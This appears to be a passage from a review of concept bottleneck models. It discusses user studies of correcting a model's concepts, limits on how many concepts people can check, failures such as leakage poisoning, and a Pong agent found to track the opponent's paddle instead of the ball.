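Newer papers still use tests of this kind. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces only the wrong concept predictions in cancer images, which requires knowing in advance which ones are wrong. The corrections raised the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes each picture in a caption and classifies the caption. Its "human intervention" adds the top concept of the picture's true class to the caption, which a person could do only by already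 knowing the class. This raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the 20 classes the model most often gets wrong.

### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues report the largest test with real users, two online studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group won a £5 bonus.

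Bogani and colleagues assigned people to four groups. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The last group could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

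| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83 | 83 |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, and the differences between them were not significant. For the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the model's answer. The researchers had chosen the items so that the model was right on 80 per cent of them, so someone who always accepted its answer would have scored only two or three points less than the people who saw the concepts.

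Concepts did help people catch the model's mistakes on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. But the concept scores may not explain the whole difference. The instructions told the concept groups what each feature meant and which kind of email it pointed to, which also gave them a short lesson in spotting fraud. A fifth group that got the lesson without the scores would have separated the two effects.

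Corrections helped with the birds but not with the emails. People changed 33 per cent of the sparrow concepts that the model had wrong and 5 per cent of those it had right. They were correct about 88 per cent of the birds for which they changed something and 79 per cent of the others. For emails, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong concepts and 9 per cent of the right ones, and changing a concept made no difference to accuracy. The email concepts were also vaguer. When two of the researchers labelled the test items, they agreed on 90 per cent of the sparrow concepts and 74 per cent of the email concepts.

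About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on sparrows to 86 per cent, which is significantly better than with the model's answer alone, but only just (p = 0.049). It also undoes the random assignment, because the people who remain may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation should have helped with the emails too, where the same exclusion produced no comparable gain. Their reply is reasonable, but the result needs repeating.

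The study also gave corrections a good chance to work, because the researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. They conclude that CBMs can help if people find the task hard, can easily judge the concepts and are willing to interact with the model. In the email task, only the last condition held, and only for some people.

Seeing the concepts did not increase people's trust in the model. Those who changed concepts rated it slightly lower than the answer-only group on one statement, that it can outperform a novice. An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data suggests that wrong concepts make people doubt correct answers when they cannot fix the concepts, but the effect was small and uncertain.

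### Dermatologists and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten skin images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM displayed its own diagnosis and 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider the doctor could move. The model classified 70 per cent of these images correctly.

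The doctors were right 78 per cent of the time. Those who moved sliders scored 78.6 per cent and those who didn't scored 78.0 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of 12. All the doctors used the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped them.

The doctors changed concepts in 32 of the 120 diagnoses. In those cases they agreed with the model's original answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in the rest. Since 66 per cent is close to the model's true accuracy, Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts helps people trust a model the right amount. A simpler explanation is that doctors changed concepts when they already disagreed with the model. The changes also did not bring the model's answers closer to the doctors' own. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's answer, and its final answers still matched the doctors' diagnoses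 in 66 per cent of these cases. The changes often made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve.

In a companion study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the dealer's first card and the total of the player's cards. Showing the concepts alongside the suggestion raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with an accurate model, and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a weaker one. Letting people change the concepts as well brought no significant further gain. Bogani and colleagues criticise the study for having only 13 people in each group and for using sliders for concepts that are either true or false.

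Many of the changes seem to have been tests of what the model responds to, rather than corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 160 of the card players' 243 changes and 45 of the doctors' 93 as adjustments, in which someone set an intermediate value or moved the same slider more than once. Most people made fewer changes as they got to know the model. Accuracy on the current case doesn't measure what they learned about it.

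Corrections have worked much better where the user is the authority on the concepts. Furby and colleagues cite a system that recommends documents based on a list of concepts describing the reader's interests. When readers edited the list, recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate. Readers know their own interests better than the system can, but a doctor may be no more certain than the model about a faint sign in an image.

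Evidence from other medical settings is limited. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) had one radiologist rate a model's concepts, reasoning and conclusions in 20 breast-imaging cases. These ratings don't show whether experts make better decisions with the model's reasoning. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

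### How many concepts can a person check?

Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts because Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues had found, in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), that people struggle to identify concepts in pictures when they have too many to consider, and that they prefer explanations with fewer than 32. A preference is weaker evidence than a measured drop in accuracy, but later researchers have tended to design their studies around this limit instead of testing it. Furby and colleagues, for example, put their concepts in a scrolling list so that people would not see them all at once.

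Many bottlenecks are far larger. The bird models have 112 concepts, the label-free ImageNet model has 4,505, and Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts. At five seconds per concept, a person would need about nine minutes to check one bird photograph and more than six hours to check one ImageNet picture.

Showing only the five concepts that contribute most makes a long list readable, but it can hide errors the user needs to correct. If a model fails to detect a bird's stripes, it gives "striped" a score close to 0. The concept then contributes too little to appear in the top five, so nothing on the list prompts the user to add it.

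One solution is to ask a person about only a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) limits the number of corrections and selects the concepts most likely to change the prediction. In the tomato example, the stripes of the tablecloth lead the model to answer "not a tomato". Setting red or round to 0 or 1 would not change that answer, but setting striped to 0 would reverse it, so a person with time to check only one concept should check striped. *ReCAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to diagnosis. It adds findings one at a time and takes the concept predictor's likely errors into account, which makes explanations shorter and much more reliable without lowering accuracy. Its tests also show that a correct diagnosis can come with a wrong explanation. Clinicians have not yet tried the method.

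### When corrections fail

A person can correct a concept to its true value and still make the model's answer worse. One cause is leakage. Correcting the score for red erased the information about size hidden in it, and the model's answer changed from cherry to tomato. Koh and colleagues' knee model with a small λ had a similar fault.

People also enter wrong values, and at the rates found in the two online studies, these can easily outnumber the right ones. If a model got 100 out of 1,000 sparrow concepts wrong, people would change 33 of those and 45 of the 900 right ones, so most changes would add an error. Good changes outnumber bad ones only if the model gets more than about 13 per cent of the concepts wrong for the sparrows, or about 29 per cent for the emails. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because some people changed a concept only to see what would happen. Even so,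 users have to be more careful when a model is better at recognising concepts.

Unusual inputs are a third cause of failure. A doctor might want to help a model with a noisy x-ray that she can still read. In an ordinary CBM, correcting every concept stops the noise from affecting the label, because the label predictor then receives only the doctor's values. A side channel still carries information from the noisy image even after she corrects every concept. So does a CEM, because its concept vectors come from the image. When the doctor marks a concept as present, noise may already have made its "present" vector unlike any the label predictor received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

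They propose a variant called MixCEM, which limits how much of the image can get through. Each concept has a "present" vector c̄⁺ that is the same for every image, plus a residual r⁺(x) computed from the image *x*. The model combines them as

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x),

and does the same for "absent". Here *p* is the model's own estimate of the probability that the concept is present, and H(p) is its entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. At *p* = 0.99 the entropy is 0.08, so 92 per cent of the residual gets through. At 0.9 this falls to 53 per cent, and at 0.5 to nothing. Noisy images make the model less certain about its concepts, so less information from the image reaches the label predictor. During training, MixCEM also has to predict the answer from the fixed vectors and the true concept labels alone, and it randomly loses some residuals, so that it can manage without them.

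To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to test images and had a program correct the concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of their models and tasks. The animal task used only a tenth of the usual concepts.

| Model and task | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
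| CBM, birds | 71.0 | 98.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM with side channel, birds | 71.8 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| CEM, everyday objects | 80.1 | 90.6 | 32.9 | 75.3 |
| MixCEM, animals | 88.7 | 98.0 | 16.7 | 83.7 |
| MixCEM, faces | 35.5 | 69.2 | 11.8 | 62.5 |

When every concept is corrected, noise makes no difference to the ordinary CBM, but the post-hoc CBM with a side channel loses 38 points. The tasks differ too much to compare all the rows directly. When models were compared on the same task, MixCEM had the highest average accuracy on noisy images, across different numbers of corrections, of any model that can make up for missing concepts. It also did well on blurred and distorted images.

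We can learn little about how well people and the model work together from the ordinary CBM's 98 per cent, because the photograph no longer affects the answer. A more realistic test would correct a few concepts and leave the rest to the model. With 20 per cent of the concept groups corrected, the CBM's accuracy on noisy birds was only 38 per cent.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose that, after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, but not on the everyday objects, whose concept labels came from CLIP. MixCEM does not always regain its full accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and a person cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable.

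### The opponent's paddle

Inspecting concepts can also reveal a fault in the model itself, which a developer can fix once instead of correcting every case. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found such a fault in programs that play Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The programs learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with the score as a reward.

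Their concept-based player starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, then uses fixed formulas to compute relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these values, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. On nine Atari games, these players did about as well as ordinary networks that learn from pixels, or better, though the researchers had added hints to the reward for some of the games.

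When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree for Pong, they saw that the player positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so their heights are almost perfectly correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

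To check this explanation, they hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The concept-based player's score dropped to that of random play. An ordinary network failed in the same way, even though it had seemed to play sensibly, because maps of the pixels that mattered to it highlighted the ball and both paddles. Those maps showed where the important pixels were, but not how the network used them.

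The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new player, which could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Removing the misleading concept did not lower the average score in the normal game, which was 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for the ordinary network. The removal worked because the player had no side channel that could still carry information about the opponent.

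Other people can make this kind of repair too. Furby and colleagues cite two studies in which people chose concepts to delete from a model tested on pictures that no longer matched its training data. Deleting the concepts they chose worked better than deleting concepts at random, and nearly as well as retraining.

For the Pong player, Delfosse and colleagues read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of having a network recognise them, so "opponent's paddle" in the tree did refer to the opponent's paddle. Most image models lack this advantage. A developer who deletes "black wing" from a bird model might be deleting a score that responds mainly to the head.
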